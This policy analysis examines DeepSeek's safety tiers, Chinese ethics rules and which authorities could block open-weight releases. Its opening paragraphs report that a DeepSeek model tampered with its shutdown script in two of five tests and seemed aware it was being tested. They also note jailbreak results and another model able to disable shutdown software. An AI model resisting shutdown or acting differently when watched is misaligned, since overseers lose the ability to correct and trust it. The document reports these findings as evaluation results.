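By DeepSeek's definitions, this model would be L1 in every risk area, so the company could publish its weights without asking the ethics committee. Yet the model tampered with its shutdown script in two cases out of five. DeepSeek says it tests both what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but only ability decides the tier. A fairly weak model that resists shutdown would therefore get an easier review than a stronger one that obeys.

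Concordia AI noticed that the model often seemed to know it was being tested, especially on the shutdown benchmark, so it might behave better or worse in real use than the 40% figure suggests. But another report describes a similar problem. In October, a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)).

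The jailbreak results matter more for open-weight models because people who download the weights can also retrain the model, which nobody can do through an API. Concordia AI's tests without guardrails may therefore understate what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

Concordia AI says DeepSeek had no say in the findings and agreed the fee in advance. The unflattering shutdown result supports that. Still, the arrangement is awkward because Concordia co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, and DeepSeek paid it to test the model. A second evaluator, paid by someone other than DeepSeek, would help.

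### Why the companies acted

No published order required DeepSeek to write its policy, but Chinese rules explain part of it. Since spring 2026, companies have needed a committee to review the ethics of their AI projects, and DeepSeek's has the official-sounding name "AI science and technology ethics committee". Its size also seems to follow China's 2023 general rules on science ethics, which set a minimum of seven members. DeepSeek may have taken a committee it needed anyway and given it a more useful job.

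Zhipu had also taken part in the commerce ministry's talks about restricting foreign access to China's best models, and it held back the GLM-5.3 weights about a month after those talks became public. The ministry may have asked Zhipu to wait, or Zhipu may have wanted to show that it could be trusted. It may equally have worried about its own cyber results.

The content of DeepSeek's policy looks more European. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and DeepSeek's four areas are almost the same as those in the EU's code of practice for such models. The European AI Office had also picked Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators. If DeepSeek expects questions from EU regulators, the policy is sensible preparation. But ChinaTechNews warns that foreign organisations using the weights in high-risk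 applications may have to do their own safety tests.

Customers and investors are another likely audience. A bank is more willing to install a model if the developer can show how the model was checked, and DeepSeek reportedly plans a stock market listing. DeepSeek also paid for a test whose results it couldn't veto, which is some evidence that it cares about the risks themselves. A company that only wanted good publicity would have taken less of a chance. Foreign law probably best explains the policy's contents, and Chinese rules probably best explain the committee, but nobody has published DeepSeek's internal reasons.

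### Will company policies become law?

Self-regulation might lead to binding rules. CAICT asked the 17 signatories for details of their safety teams and tests to collect good practice, which a regulator could later make compulsory. DeepSeek's tiers also resemble proposals by Chinese legal scholars. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested a three-part system at the court roundtable in May. Companies would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Companies generally could not publish core technology that affects national security.

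Officials who wanted a system like Chen's could now borrow DeepSeek's methods, and other champions would find it hard to call those methods impossible. DeepSeek allows itself to publish an L3 model if it finds a large enough safety margin. The main change under Chen's system would be that the state makes that decision.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants an outright ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Applied strictly, the ban would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3, since Zhipu advertised the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, and it might stop nearly every good coding model. A regulator would have to decide what level of ability is truly dangerous, and DeepSeek's relative tiers don't provide one.

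Less hopefully, company policies may replace binding rules. An official under pressure to support the industry can point to DeepSeek's committee and say the problem is being handled. The company gets credit for caution and keeps control of its release schedule. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests, and DeepSeek would face no penalty for breaking this one.

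So far the second reading fits better. Two years after the industry pledge, its signatories still face no binding duty to test for severe risks before publishing weights. But DeepSeek's policy is only days old, so regulators have had little time to base rules on it. Securities law might give the policy some force before a safety law does. If DeepSeek describes its safeguards in a prospectus, it could be liable for false statements about them. It would then be punished for misleading investors, though not for publishing a dangerous model.

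### Who could block a release?

No published Chinese rule clearly allows a regulator to block the release of a model's weights because the model is dangerous, though several authorities have powers that come close.

| Authority | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Can refuse a filing number or suspend a public service | Posting weights for download isn't clearly a service |
| Commerce ministry | Can restrict technology exports for national security | Covers transfers abroad, and its current proposal favours open-source releases |
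| Security agencies | Broad powers over threats to national security | No published test of when a model's weights are such a threat |

The commerce ministry has the best legal claim to authority over a release. Its October proposal would give open-source releases an automatic licence, which suggests it considers a release a kind of export. If so, it could remove the automatic licence for the most dangerous models. But export law deals with technology leaving the country, so a company could still give the weights to people inside China, and criminals there could use them to attack hospitals as easily as criminals abroad could.

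Officials have at least considered going further. In talks reported in July 2026, they discussed limits on both closed and open models, including unreleased ones, according to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026). They also raised the idea of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China thinks Beijing wanted a say over releases like the one Washington was developing with American companies. Moonshot published K3's weights anyway, less than three weeks after the reports.

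Beijing wouldn't necessarily need a law to stop a release. Webster is confident that the government can do it "through legal or other means", and the Nvidia case shows that an unpublished instruction can be enough. Beijing is not publicly known to have blocked a release of weights, but it could have done so unnoticed, because a model kept closed at an official's request would look much like Alibaba's best Qwen 3.6 model, which the company decided to keep on its own servers.

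Webster concludes that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, since the internet in China is closely monitored and the best models need expensive hardware. They might reconsider if faced with a threat to important Chinese computer systems or proof that a model could help someone create a new pathogen. Even then, officials could decide that removing dangerous material from the training data was enough.

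They may also feel they have time. Webster reports the common view in Silicon Valley that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, so the United States should run into any new danger first. But three days before his article came out, Zhipu announced a model that it said beat Mythos 5 at one kind of hacking test. A Chinese champion could also be the first to publish the weights of a model with a given dangerous skill, even if an American company had built one earlier and kept it closed.

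Beijing would probably stop a champion if officials knew beforehand that a particular model threatened China itself. It is much less likely to act on a result like V4 Pro's 40%, which is alarming but has harmed nobody. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that Xi's July speech also called for technological monitoring and early warning. Export registration could provide that warning, but a company releasing open-source technology can basically go ahead once it has reported, leaving officials no time to test the model.
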